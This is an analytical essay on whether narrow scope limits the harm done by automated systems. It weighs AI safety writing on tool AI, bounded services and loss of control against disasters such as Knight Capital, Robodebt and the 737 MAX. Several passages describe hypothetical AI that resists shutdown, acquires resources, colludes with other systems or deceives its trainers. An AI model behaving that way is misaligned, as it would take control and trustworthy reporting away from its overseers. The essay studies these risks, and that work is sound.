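# Does narrow scope limit harm? Evidence from disasters with specialised automation

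## What "narrow" means and what narrow scope is supposed to limit

A narrow system is an automated system that does one kind of task. A thermostat is narrow, and so are a chess program and the software that passes a stockbroker's orders to an exchange. The term comes from artificial intelligence (AI), where it distinguishes these systems from general-purpose ones such as chatbots, which write, translate, program and give advice. Some proposals for AI safety rely heavily on the claim that a system with only one task is much easier to keep safe than a general one. Specialised automation has helped to run markets, aircraft, weapons and welfare offices for decades, and some of it has failed disastrously. Those failures provide a partial test of the claim.

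The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of general-purpose AI by more than 100 experts, uses "narrow AI" only for systems built to do one task or a few closely related ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. The boundary is not firm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaFold, a program that predicts how proteins fold, as highly intelligent in a narrow domain and lacking generality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a later version, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose, because biologists can adapt such models to a variety of other tasks. Narrowness is therefore a matter of degree, and it helps to speak of a system's scope, meaning the range of tasks its makers or owners intend it to perform, which is small for a kitchen timer and large for a smartphone.

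A system with only one job is narrow in this sense, regardless of how skilled it is or how it came to have that job. A chess program that beats every human player is narrow. So is a general-purpose AI model that an office uses only to process invoices, although the model could do far more.

### Scope and authority

Authority is what a system can change without a person's approval, such as money, records or the control surfaces of an aircraft. A budgeting app that displays a bank balance has almost no authority. A standing order does a simpler job but has more authority, because it moves money every month.

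A thermostat and the trip system of a nuclear reactor are equally narrow. Each has one task, which is to check measurements against a limit and switch something when a reading crosses it. The trip system shuts the reactor down when temperature, pressure or some other reading leaves its safe range. A thermostat that fails leaves a room cold, but a trip system can take a power station off the grid by acting without cause, or leave a reactor running in an emergency by failing to act.

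Authority of this kind is hard to quantify. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021), which applies theories of industrial accidents to AI, gives the example of a component that controls cooling in a nuclear plant. One analyst might assume that a backup would take over and put the worst case at a lost day of production. Another might assume that the backup fails too and count the loss of the reactor core. A third might also assume that the containment building fails and count harm to millions of people. The component's task is the same in all three estimates, which differ only in their assumptions about the equipment around it.

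Two AI financial advisers can likewise work in the same field while one only recommends trades and the other executes them. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses this example to explain why it scores AI agents (AI systems that pursue goals with little supervision) on separate scales. Its "generality" scale is close to scope and its "efficacy" scale is close to authority, and both run from 0 to 5. Waymo's self-driving car scores 2 for generality because driving is one bundle of related tasks, and 4 for efficacy because the car acts directly on the physical world and few of its actions are reversible. ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot, scores 3 for generality but only 2 for efficacy, since a person had to carry out whatever it proposed. AlphaGo, which only plays the board game Go, scores 1 on both.

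These scores are rough judgements, and the scheme behind them suits some systems better than others. It sorts environments into simulated, physical, and "mediated" ones, the last being those in which people turn the system's output into action. Software that sends orders to a stock exchange fits none of these well, because its orders are real, no person has to act on its output, and it handles no physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that speed, scale and reversibility could be added as dimensions. For software that moves money or edits records, these would probably matter more than the type of environment.

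### Coupling, time to stop and alignment

Coupling is how directly and quickly a change in one part of a larger system forces changes in others. It depends on the surroundings as much as on the machine. One driver braking on a crowded motorway makes hundreds of others brake, but on an empty road it affects nobody. Williams and Yampolskiy, following the sociologist Charles Perrow, distinguish coupling from complexity. They class railways and dams as tightly coupled but simple in their interactions, and universities as complex but loosely coupled. Chemical plants and space missions are both tightly coupled and complex, which makes accidents harder to predict.

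Time to stop is the time from the first wrong action until someone or something halts or overrules the system. A garden sprinkler with a stuck valve wastes water for ten minutes if its owner is at home and for two weeks if the owner is on holiday. For AI, Williams and Yampolskiy name four factors that determine whether people can step in: the delay before an output takes effect, how visible the system's state is, how much attention its operators pay, and whether they can correct a fault once they find it.

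Any of the four can fail. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study of recorded AI incidents, cites American road-safety investigators who found many crashes in which a driver-assistance system returned control to the driver less than one second before impact. A system that works slowly can also go uncorrected for a long time. In Arkansas, an algorithm that set home-care hours for disabled people miscalculated them for more than 19% of recipients. People complained, but according to Hoffmann, neither the agency nor the software vendor found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the program.

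Alignment means making a system pursue what the people responsible for it intend. A satnav that minimises driving time may send a car towing a caravan down a lane too tight to turn round in. The satnav works, but its goal differs slightly from the driver's. Alignment is different from control. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, and people might still control a misaligned one if the safeguards are good enough. Whether any safeguards would be good enough for highly capable systems is disputed. Narrow scope is attractive partly because it seems to be a safeguard that would work even where alignment is imperfect.

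### Three claims in one

The idea that narrow systems are safer combines three claims, and evidence against one of them may leave the others standing.

- (a) Narrow scope caps how much damage one failure can do.
- (b) Narrow scope makes a system easier to specify and to test.
- (c) Narrow scope removes the danger that the system plans against correction, for example by hiding what it does or by resisting shutdown.

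The weak form of claim (a) is nearly a truism. Williams and Yampolskiy write that the harm current AI does "is limited to power that we put directly in their control". This limit depends on a system's authority, and a system with one task may have a great deal of authority. The stronger form says that narrow scope itself limits harm. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel come close to this when they write that highly specialised agents can cause serious trouble within their own domains but "are unlikely to generate systemic effects across multiple sectors". Past failures provide direct evidence about the stronger form, since investigators can trace how far the damage spread.

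Even for a household gadget, the maximum possible harm is easy to misjudge. Williams and Yampolskiy estimated that someone with full control of a robot vacuum cleaner's movements could do at most about $200 of damage. They then added a note that a similar robot had caught the hair of a person asleep on the floor, who needed paramedics to get free, which was more harm than they had thought possible.

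Claim (b) assumes that a small task presents fewer situations to foresee. The opposite is what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an open-ended domain, where there are so many possible scenarios that developers cannot anticipate and test them all. But a system with a narrow scope can still operate in an open-ended domain. A self-driving car only drives, but it has to deal with pedestrians, roadworks and bad weather. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel link the difficulty of checking an agent to the complexity of its goals, which they score separately from its generality. They give the Waymo car 4 for goal complexity, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose chatbot with access to software tools.

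"Testing" also covers two activities. Casper and colleagues separate verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification and the finished system meet the needs of users and society. Verification can catch an implementation error, where the system does something its design did not intend, but it will miss a specification error, where the system follows a design that is wrong for the situation. A small task makes verification easier, but it may not help validation as much, because a short and clear specification can still be the wrong one.

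On claim (c), Casper and colleagues argue that AI systems are hardest to align or control when they combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would be highly autonomous and intelligent, but in their view its low generality would leave only a "negligible" risk of loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* helps explain this reasoning by distinguishing the capabilities a system would need to undermine human control from its propensity to use them that way. A route planner that holds no information about its operators lacks the capability to deceive them, whatever its objective.

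Some of the agreement on this point comes from definitions. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. This definition excludes narrow systems, whatever the evidence about them. *The Singapore Consensus* also leaves narrow systems such as self-driving cars outside its scope. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) takes a wider view, on which people can lose control through sufficient disruption alone, even if no AI gains it. A program that does no planning could cause such disruption. Claim (c) could therefore be correct and still cover only one of the ways people lose control.

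### The cases

Each failure in the table involved an automated system with one job, or several such systems interacting. These cases are famous because they went badly, so they cannot show how often narrow systems fail.

| Case | Date | The one job | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile batteries | February 1991; March and April 2003 | Track incoming missiles and aircraft and fire interceptors at them | A missed missile killed 28 American soldiers in 1991; in 2003 batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen |
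| US "flash crash" | 6 May 2010 | Buy and sell futures and shares by fixed rules | US share indices fell several per cent within minutes, then regained most of the loss; exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades |
| Knight Capital | 1 August 2012 | Route share orders to exchanges | The firm lost more than $440 million in about 45 minutes |
| Michigan unemployment insurance | 2013–2015 | Detect fraud in benefit claims | Tens of thousands of people faced false findings of fraud |
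| Australia's "Robodebt" | 2015–2019 | Calculate welfare overpayments from income data | The government raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people |
| Boeing 737 MAX | October 2018; March 2019 | Push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor shows it too high | Two crashes killed 346 people |
| Cryptocurrency liquidations | 10–11 October 2025 | Close traders' positions when their collateral runs short | Exchanges force-closed about $19 billion of positions |
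| Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage | 19–20 October 2025 | Keep the internet address records of a database service up to date | Websites and apps around the world failed or slowed for much of a day |

### Why ordinary software counts as evidence

Engineers wrote the rules for most of the software in the table by hand, without machine learning. It can still help us judge proposals about AI because, like narrow AI, it acts on its own within a fixed task. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 AI textbook, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel quote, defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, a definition that would include a thermostat.

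Williams and Yampolskiy appear to disagree, since they put a simple hand-written rule at level 0 on their scale of autonomy. But they are asking whether a program searches for its own means to a goal, which a fixed rule does not do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask whether a system can act without step-by-step direction from outside, as unattended software does. The second sense is the one that matters for how much damage a failure does before anybody intervenes.

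Hand-written software is therefore a fair test of claims (a) and (b), and even favors them. Engineers can read every line of it, and it acts unexpectedly only when it contains a bug or meets a situation its designers did not foresee. If a small scope makes systems easy to specify and test, the benefit should show up in such software. Researchers who study AI incidents already look well beyond advanced models. The database Hoffmann uses covers algorithmic systems generally, and many of the harms in it came from single-purpose systems.

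The comparison can't test claim (c), because none of the software in the table plans. Williams and Yampolskiy rate conventional software at level 0 for goal complexity and potential to escape confinement. Such a program can be very hard to stop, but only because of how people built it or what they connected it to. Its failures don't show whether a narrow system that could plan would resist correction.

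Modern narrow AI could turn out worse or better than the software in these cases, which did not learn from data. A trained model can fail on inputs unlike its training data, in ways that no engineer wrote and no one can find by reading the code. But a capable model might also flag an absurd order or an impossible debt that a hand-written rule would process without a check.

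## The case that narrow AI is safer

Most people who argue for narrow AI worry about losing control of general AI. They therefore defend claim (c), that a narrow system will not plan against correction, more firmly than claim (a), that its failures stay small. Several say that narrow systems can do great damage.

### Tool AI

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, makes his version of this case in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argues that the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. AI with a high degree of all three would rival or replace people, and he wants nobody to build it until they can guarantee that it is safe. He calls AI without this combination Tool AI, meaning AI that people can use and control.

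Aguirre grades systems by how many of three properties they have (autonomy, generality and high capability). The least problematic have only one. An auction bidding bot is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable. A small language model is general but not autonomous or very capable, and AlphaGo is very capable but narrow and easy to control. Systems with two are more useful but riskier, and he expects managing them to take major effort. He adds that tools such as chainsaws are not inherently safe, but they are not inherently unsafe in the way a pet tiger is.

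The bidding bot has a tiny scope, but it can spend its owner's money without the owner approving each bid. Ranking it among the safest systems makes sense if the danger is a machine that escapes control, but less sense if the danger is a large loss, since a trading algorithm is also a kind of bidding bot.

Besides narrowness, Aguirre wants people to stay closely involved in what a system does and to keep the important decisions for themselves. He would require any system that acts by itself to come with guarantees that limit its "scope of action". He defines a guarantee as a probability that something will happen, together with a reason to believe that number. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already work this way when they publish a mean time between failures or an expected number of accidents. For a bidding bot, the guarantee might be that the chance of spending more than $10,000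 in a day is below one in a million, because the bank enforces a limit. For more complex software, Aguirre hopes that mathematical proof will provide the reasons.

Such a guarantee restricts authority, so a versatile assistant with a firm spending limit might pass the test even though a bot with one task and no limit would fail it.

Aguirre's answer to whether people can manage powerful tools is "a clear...maybe". He thinks that systems about as powerful as the best of early 2025 are probably manageable if there is enough will and coordination. The dangers he lists for Tool AI include chemical weapons, fraud, lost jobs and the automation of decisions that should not be automated, such as judicial ones. He also concedes that narrow systems may handle unusual cases poorly because they are narrow, and he gives driving as an example of a task that seems narrow but is not. Aguirre thus makes claim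 (c), accepts claim (b) for some tasks and does not make claim (a).

### A task that people can specify and test

The general argument for narrow systems has three parts. If a system has only a few tasks, its designers can specify what counts as success. They can also test it on a representative sample of inputs, because having few tasks limits the inputs it will receive. Finally, a system that only has to finish a small job gains nothing by acquiring power. The first two parts make up claim (b), and the third is the basis of claim (c).

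A paper on AI in policing, *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), relies on the first two. It recommends that public agencies prefer a narrow tool wherever one can do the job and they have the data and expertise to build it. The paper attributes much of the safety of narrow AI to its development conditions: "bounded tasks, defined data, measurable outputs", and a body of earlier work on the same problem. It argues that general-purpose AI has no comparable development process to make assurance manageable. In many cases, however, no narrow tool will be available, because the data do not exist, the task is too new or development costs too much.

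If narrow AI is safer because of how people build it, a general-purpose model that an agency assigns to one task won't necessarily be as safe. Nobody collected its training data for that task or designed it around a measurable output.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, developed claim (b) further in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposed that AI could grow into a large collection of services, each performing a task for a client, instead of the single agent others had pictured, which would improve itself and pursue its own goals. Translation would be one service, engineering design another, and developing new services a third. Together they could do everything people expect from a general AI, without any one system having to be a general agent.

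This arrangement separates development from use. Engineers can train an AI system, stop the training and release a fixed version. They can test that version at length before anyone relies on it, and it will not change during use. In Drexler's example, a fleet of self-driving cars can send driving data to one development centre, which trains the next version on all of it and tests the result before release.

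Drexler also argues that if *N* copies of a system are in use and engineers promptly correct the cause of each new error, the chance that any particular copy runs into a given error is at most about 1/*N*. One copy runs into the error first, and the others receive the correction. With a million cars, each owner's risk from that error would be one in a million. The argument works if the copies run into the error one at a time and the correction arrives before the second copy does. If something triggers the error in every copy at once, they all fail together because they run the same software.

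Drexler does not think the first step, a written objective, requires a formal definition of the task. He points out that nobody has a formal definition of a good translation, yet engineers build translation systems that stick to translating. The training examples, the measure of quality and the limits on computing time define the task well enough. He also denies that a narrow task requires narrow knowledge. A good translator needs to know about sport, chemistry and history, and a machine could know all of this and still only translate. On his account, a system can therefore have broad knowledge and still be safe, provided that its task is bounded.

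### No reason to seek power

Claim (c) is a response to instrumental convergence, an older argument about advanced AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that agents with very different final goals would tend to adopt some of the same intermediate ones. They would try to preserve themselves, keep their goals unchanged, become more intelligent, improve their technology and acquire resources, because each helps with almost any aim. An agent that reasoned this way would resist being switched off.

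Drexler accepts the argument, but only for goals of indefinite scope that concern the indefinite future. A translation system's goal is limited to translating the sentence it is given. Acquiring more computers or preventing its own replacement would not improve the translation, and would waste time and resources that its developers want to save. Training the system harder on its task should therefore suppress such behaviour. Drexler argues that greater intelligence does not change this, citing Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent a system is places almost no restriction on what its goals can be. Writers often cite the thesis to warn that a highly intelligent machine might have terrible aims, but Drexler uses it to show that such a machine could also have a narrow goal.

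The argument is about bounded tasks, which are not quite the same as narrow ones. Drexler recalls a remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that a machine told only to play the best possible game of chess could serve that goal by converting every available resource into chess-playing machinery. Chess is a very narrow task, but "best possible" has no upper limit. Drexler also gives a more realistic example, in which someone gives a learning system access to the internet and tells it to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. The system could profit by betting that a share price will fall and then manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. Its single objective is easy to state and measure, but the system is dangerous because no amount of money is enough and it can act almost anywhere.

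Claim (c) therefore holds only if the system has few tasks and each task has an end and a limit on time and resources. Most jobs that people give to narrow systems meet these conditions, so the claim is plausible in practice, but the job of earning as much as possible by trading does not.

Drexler returned to the proposal after large language models, the technology behind chatbots, had changed the field. In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 Years*, he wrote that these systems were very different from anything he had anticipated, but that his abstract model of AI development still fitted quite well. His *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026) describes how bounded systems could carry out large projects. Several AI models propose competing plans, and others criticise them. People choose among the plans with AI advice. Specialised systems, each "with defined authority and resources",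 then carry out the pieces while others monitor the results. He argues that assigning a system to finish a job on time and within budget rewards it for using fewer resources.

None of this amounts to claim (a). The 2019 report has a section titled "The AI-services model brings ample risks", and Drexler expected ordinary problems such as failures, abuse and economic disruption to arrive sooner than most people thought, perhaps in more acute forms. He also warned that connected services might together begin to behave like an agent that nobody had designed. In the later essay he acknowledges that AI systems may still exploit flaws in their instructions or deceive the people who train them, but he regards these as problems of engineering and governance, not as inevitable results of capability.

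*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) is a little more cautious about claim (c). It argues that people might safely run narrow agents, such as self-driving cars, if limited abilities keep the risk of losing control small enough, though never zero. It also recommends restricting the agent's actions, so that a driving system can only drive and a drug-discovery system can only operate its laboratory equipment. A separate AI that pursues no goals could also check each proposed action for likely harm. The paper warns that narrow systems might collude with one another, but Drexler thinks designers can avoid this by giving systems different information and opposing roles.

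### Failures that leave a second chance

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy comes closest to defending claim (a). In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) compare failures of narrow AI with breaches of computer security. When security fails, someone may lose money, privacy or even their life, but the damage is usually "unpleasant but tolerable". Yampolskiy and Spellchecker consider failures of narrow AI equally serious, whereas a single failure of a superintelligent system might kill everyone.

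Yampolskiy and Spellchecker base their argument more on whether people can recover from a failure than on its size. A bank can repair the hole after a breach and do better next time, and breaches are usually partial. Neither would be true of a superintelligence that escaped control. Security experts can therefore aim to reduce the number of successful attacks, while the designers of a superintelligence would have to prevent every one. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker think no safety mechanism can achieve this, because every security system eventually fails. They also expect narrow AI to fail regularly, and summarise its history in a rule: "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." A general system could fail at everything narrow systems do, and in new ways that combine those failures.

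This supports a relative version of claim (a), in which the worst failure of a narrow system is less bad than the worst failure of a general one. It does not limit how bad the narrow failure can be. The paper's list of past failures includes a robot that killed a man in 2015 and the false alarm of 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported a nuclear attack. The false alarm ended harmlessly, but it could have set off a nuclear war, which would have been much worse than a typical security breach.

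Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also believe that narrow AI could deliver most of the benefits people want from AI. They call a system domain-specific if it would need significant redesign to work in another domain. The chess computer Deep Blue qualifies because it would need such a redesign to sort mail. A general-purpose model assigned to sorting mail would not qualify. They consider it an open problem to distinguish narrow projects from ones that might produce general AI.

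In *Some Thoughts on Risks from Narrow, Non-Agentic AI*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked how much lasting harm could come from narrow AI that does not act as an agent. One risk he considered was that a bug or virus could bring down a single AI system that ran the internet or the electricity grid. He called this "a fairly predictable problem that normal mechanisms will handle", partly because people already mistrust AI and doubt that it is robust. He thought addictive AI might become a large public health problem but not a catastrophe. One reader replied that the flash crash of 2010 suggested normal mechanisms were more fragile than Ngo assumed.

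Ngo called his discussion very speculative, and his standard for serious harm was high. He was asking what could damage humanity's long-term prospects, so he could count a failure that bankrupted a company or cut off a country's electricity for a day as one that institutions can handle. He made exceptions for narrow AI that might help a small elite hold power indefinitely, make war between great powers more likely or put destructive weapons in more hands. His argument is a form of claim (a) that sets the limit on harm very high, and it relies on institutions at least as much as on narrow scope.

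In the comments, Ngo suggested to Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, that Facebook's news feed steers the world towards political polarisation in a weak sense, without being an agent. Christiano answered that it does so only as a toaster steers the world towards more toast. He said that improving the feed would not make it better at polarising people, because nobody selects its actions for that result. He was more concerned about systems that people choose for their long-term effects, and he agreed that reasoning which does not steer the future in this way is not a worry.

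Christiano raised a problem with the idea that training a system on short tasks keeps its aims short-term. Developers train AI on tasks with quick results and may then use it on longer ones. A model that learned to plan over 100 days might then plan over 10,000, and pursue an extended version of the goals it had learned. Ngo saw little reason to expect such a system to keep a strong preference for easily measured goals. Christiano thought it was a wide-open empirical question how trained systems extend what they learn. The problem applies to trained agents with a single job, but not to hand-written software, because programmers set its planning horizon.

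### Proposals that exempt narrow AI

Some recent proposals would write the distinction between narrow and general AI into law. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains one of the most detailed, a draft treaty. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Under the plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². It would also restrict research on more capable general models. The plan explicitly exempts "safe, application-specific AI activities, such as self-driving cars".

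The limits on training are based on computing power, not scope. Many narrow systems would fall below them because they need less computing power. Aguirre estimates that training AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computing power used for GPT-4, a general-purpose language model released in 2023. A small general model would also fall below the limits, but they would apply to a very large narrow model unless the treaty's exceptions covered it.

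Scher and colleagues rely almost entirely on claim (c) to justify treating narrow AI differently. They expect AI that remains a tool to bring severe dangers, including economic upheaval, war, biological weapons and police states. They write that these might be "unprecedented catastrophes" but that "humanity can probably survive them". They think humanity might not survive AI that is no longer a passive tool and can permanently take power from people. A policy based on this reasoning could succeed completely and still allow narrow systems to cause disasters on any scale short of extinction.

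The news site Transformer draws the same distinction to argue for more concern about narrow systems. Its article *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* accepts that loss of control depends on general AI but argues that many other serious risks do not. For example, a malicious expert could design a biological weapon with a model that is powerful only in biology.

A scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further than the treaty and gives narrow systems more freedom to act than far more capable general ones. The public comes to see general AI as threatening, and a strong taboo restricts it to suggesting actions for a person to approve, or acting alone in closed settings where everyone affected has consented. Narrow systems, such as the algorithms that run social media, may affect the public without consent. The paper notes that the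 line between the two kinds would always be a judgement call.

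## The case that harm depends on authority and connections, not scope

Research on industrial accidents traces many of the worst ones to the way parts of a system affect one another, and most of those parts do very narrow tasks. This gives reason to doubt that a system's task determines how much harm its failure can do, and so to doubt that having only one task justifies giving a system more freedom.

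### Accidents that operators cannot foresee

Much of this research goes back to Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), which classifies technologies by how tightly their parts are coupled and how complex their interactions are. Tightly coupled parts have no slack between them. Interactions are complex when parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or immediately understand. Perrow argued that a system with both tight coupling and complex interactions will eventually have an accident in which several small failures combine before anyone can work out what is happening. He called these accidents "normal" because the system's design makes them inevitable, even if they are rare.

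His main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The defence analyst Paul Scharre retells it in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). A seal in the cooling system leaked, and moisture from it reached an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started automatically, but someone had left a valve on their line closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. The reactor overheated and shut itself down, but its core kept producing heat. As the pressure rose, a relief valve opened to let off steam and then stuck open, and its indicator light failed too.

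All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost $1 billion.

The relief valve had one function, which was to open when the pressure was too high and close when it fell. The seal, the pumps and the indicator lights also had one function each, and the plant as a whole only made electricity. These narrow functions did not contain the accident, because problems in one part spread to others.

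Perrow doubted that more safety equipment would solve the problem, since every addition makes a system more complex. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that society should abandon a technology if an accident could be catastrophic and less dangerous alternatives exist.

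### Organisations that rarely fail

Other researchers studied organisations that do hazardous work but have very good safety records, including air traffic control and aircraft carrier crews. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan's summary of their view, that organisations, "properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties". The researchers say these organisations put safety first, train constantly, duplicate important equipment and let junior staff act on a danger without waiting for orders. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

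The US Navy's submarines are good evidence for this view. Between 1915 and 1963 the navy lost 16 of them outside combat, about one every three years. After losing the USS *Thresher* in 1963, it introduced strict checks on design, materials and construction. Over the next 40 years it lost one submarine, which had not passed those checks. Scharre, who gives these figures, doubts that many different armed forces could apply the same discipline to autonomous weapons.

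Perrow replied that normal accidents come from the characteristics of a system and will happen whether or not an organisation follows these practices. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) support him on the evidence, arguing that the organisations with good records were not tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far apart, so controllers can correct a mistake before it causes harm. Aircraft carriers were observed in peacetime, when they can delay or divert planes.

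But Dulac and colleagues also consider Perrow too pessimistic. They think he equated safety engineering with adding backups, when designers can also simplify a system, loosen its connections or limit the consequences of an accident. Lifeboats, for example, can save lives even if the shipbuilder did not foresee why the ship would sink.

Williams and Yampolskiy summarise a later attempt to reconcile the two schools, according to which each describes a different period in an organisation's life. Good practice prevents accidents for years, but staff gradually drift from written procedures as they find quicker ways to work. If an emergency then requires everyone to coordinate closely, they are no longer prepared. Perrow rejected this too, because he thought complexity and coupling did not depend on time.

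The dispute over whether discipline or slack explains the good records is unresolved. Neither explanation involves the number of tasks, and an aircraft carrier has a great many of them.

### Parts that work in a system that fails

Nancy Leveson, one of the three critics of both schools, thinks the schools wrongly assume that an accident starts with something breaking. In her introduction to the *STPA Handbook*, a guide to a hazard analysis method, she writes that accidents can also come from unsafe interactions among components that all work.

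Dulac and colleagues give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. Its legs produced stray signals when they unfolded during the descent. Engineers had written the landing software to interpret such signals as touchdown, so it switched off the engines too early and the spacecraft crashed. The legs and the software both performed correctly, but their designers had not accounted for how the legs would affect the software.

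*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* describes Leveson's alternative as treating safety "as a control problem rather than simply a failure problem". People, procedures and software have to keep a system's parts, and the interactions between them, within safe limits. An accident means these controls were missing or inadequate. An engineer can therefore measure a valve's reliability on a workbench, but cannot tell whether the valve is safe without knowing what plant it will go into.

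This weakens claim (b), that narrow systems are easier to specify and test. Testing a narrow system by itself can show that it does its job, but not what will happen when its results reach the systems and people connected to it.

Hoffmann describes a case of this kind with a narrow AI system. In 2016 the Chicago police introduced ShotSpotter, which uses microphones to detect gunfire. An evaluation in 2024 found that it led to about 70 dispatches a day, double the earlier number. Officers responded more slowly to emergency calls and were less likely to make an arrest. The system only detected gunshots, but every alert drew on the same officers who answered emergency calls. Hoffmann uses the term "integration harm" for damage that a system does while functioning as intended, as a side effect of where people deploy it.

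### The same task with different damage potential

Scharre applies this research to weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. He defines a system's damage potential as the damage it could do, if it failed, before a person could correct it. For a weapon, this depends on how destructive each attack is, how often it attacks, how long correction takes, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel.

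He compares several weapons that all destroy enemy radars and could use the same sensor and targeting software. One is the HARM, a missile that flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. If its software mistakes a friendly radar for an enemy one, the missile can hit only what comes into view during the flight, and its operators can decide not to fire another. The Harpy, a drone that destroys itself when it attacks, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. It can also hit only one target, but it has far more opportunity to find a wrong one.

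Scharre then imagines a reusable drone with several missiles. If it has to radio a person for approval before each attack, the same software fault does little more damage than it would in a HARM. If the drone needs no approval, it could keep attacking the wrong targets, perhaps over thousands of miles, until it ran out of ammunition.

The reusable drones are hypothetical, but the comparison is useful because it keeps scope the same. All the weapons hunt radars, yet the damage from one fault ranges from a single mistaken strike to a long series.

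Scharre also warns that copies of a weapon share their software, so a fault in one is probably present in all of them. Soldiers make fatal mistakes too, but thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same one. An army should therefore add up the damage potential of every copy in use. Drexler's argument about *N* copies fails when the copies share faults in this way.

Requiring a person's approval reduces the potential for harm only if that person really checks. Hoffmann describes how voice-recognition software flagged 97% of the recordings of an English test taken by immigrants to Britain, supposedly because someone else had sat the test for them. Two staff members had to agree before they could invalidate a result. Despite the implausible number of alerts, they invalidated more than half of the flagged tests, and the government cancelled thousands of visas. The software had considerable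 authority in practice, although officially it could not reject anyone.

ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on autonomous weapons, argues that autonomy is most useful in the same conditions that make it most dangerous, such as when decisions must be made too fast to ask a person, or when the enemy has cut communications.

### A rough model

These arguments suggest a simple formula for the size of a single failure:

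**harm = damage per action × actions per second × time to stop × spread to other systems**

Damage per action depends on a system's authority, and spread depends on its connections to other systems. Spread equals 1 if the damage stays where it began, and 3 if every dollar of direct damage causes two more dollars of damage elsewhere. Because the formula multiplies the factors, a high value for one can make up for a low value for another. Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes, or about $163,000 per second. A system that makes one $1,000 mistake an hour would do $44 million of damage in about five years if nobody stopped it.

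Scope does not appear in the formula. Suppose an online shop has two systems, a program that only issues refunds and an assistant that writes letters, books travel, reviews contracts and orders supplies. Both develop a fault. The refund program starts paying customers who have not asked for refunds, and some of the shop's own payments then fail for lack of money, which increases the loss by half. The assistant keeps ordering supplies that nobody needs.

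| | Refund program | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | One | Many |
| Damage per action | $40 | $500 |
| Actions per second | 5 | 1/600 (one every ten minutes) |
| Time to stop | 30 minutes (1,800 seconds) | 8 hours (28,800 seconds) |
| Spread | 1.5 | 1 |
| Harm | $540,000 | $24,000 |

The refund program does more than 22 times as much harm as the assistant, although each of its mistakes costs less and the staff stop it 16 times sooner. Suppose the shop now requires a person's approval once refunds reach $10,000 in an hour. The faulty program's scope would not change, but it would reach that limit after 50 seconds, and the total harm would fall to $15,000, less than the assistant's.

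The formula is crude because it assumes that every wrong action does the same damage and ignores natural limits, such as an account running out of money. It also leaves out how often failures happen, which matters as much as their size. Scharre points out that a weapon with a one in 10,000 chance of hitting friendly forces could hit them hundreds of times over millions of encounters, even though a policymaker might consider those odds safe. If narrow systems are easier to test, they may fail less often, even if their worst failures are no smaller.

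### How scope could still matter

The shop example shows that a narrower system can do more harm, but not that it usually will. Defenders of narrow AI can accept the formula and reply that narrow scope indirectly lowers each factor. A refund program needs access to one account, whereas an assistant that handles whatever comes up needs access to many. The assistant's worst possible action is therefore likely to be worse, and its mistakes can spread to other systems in more ways. People may also notice sooner when a single-purpose system goes wrong, because they know what its normal work looks like.

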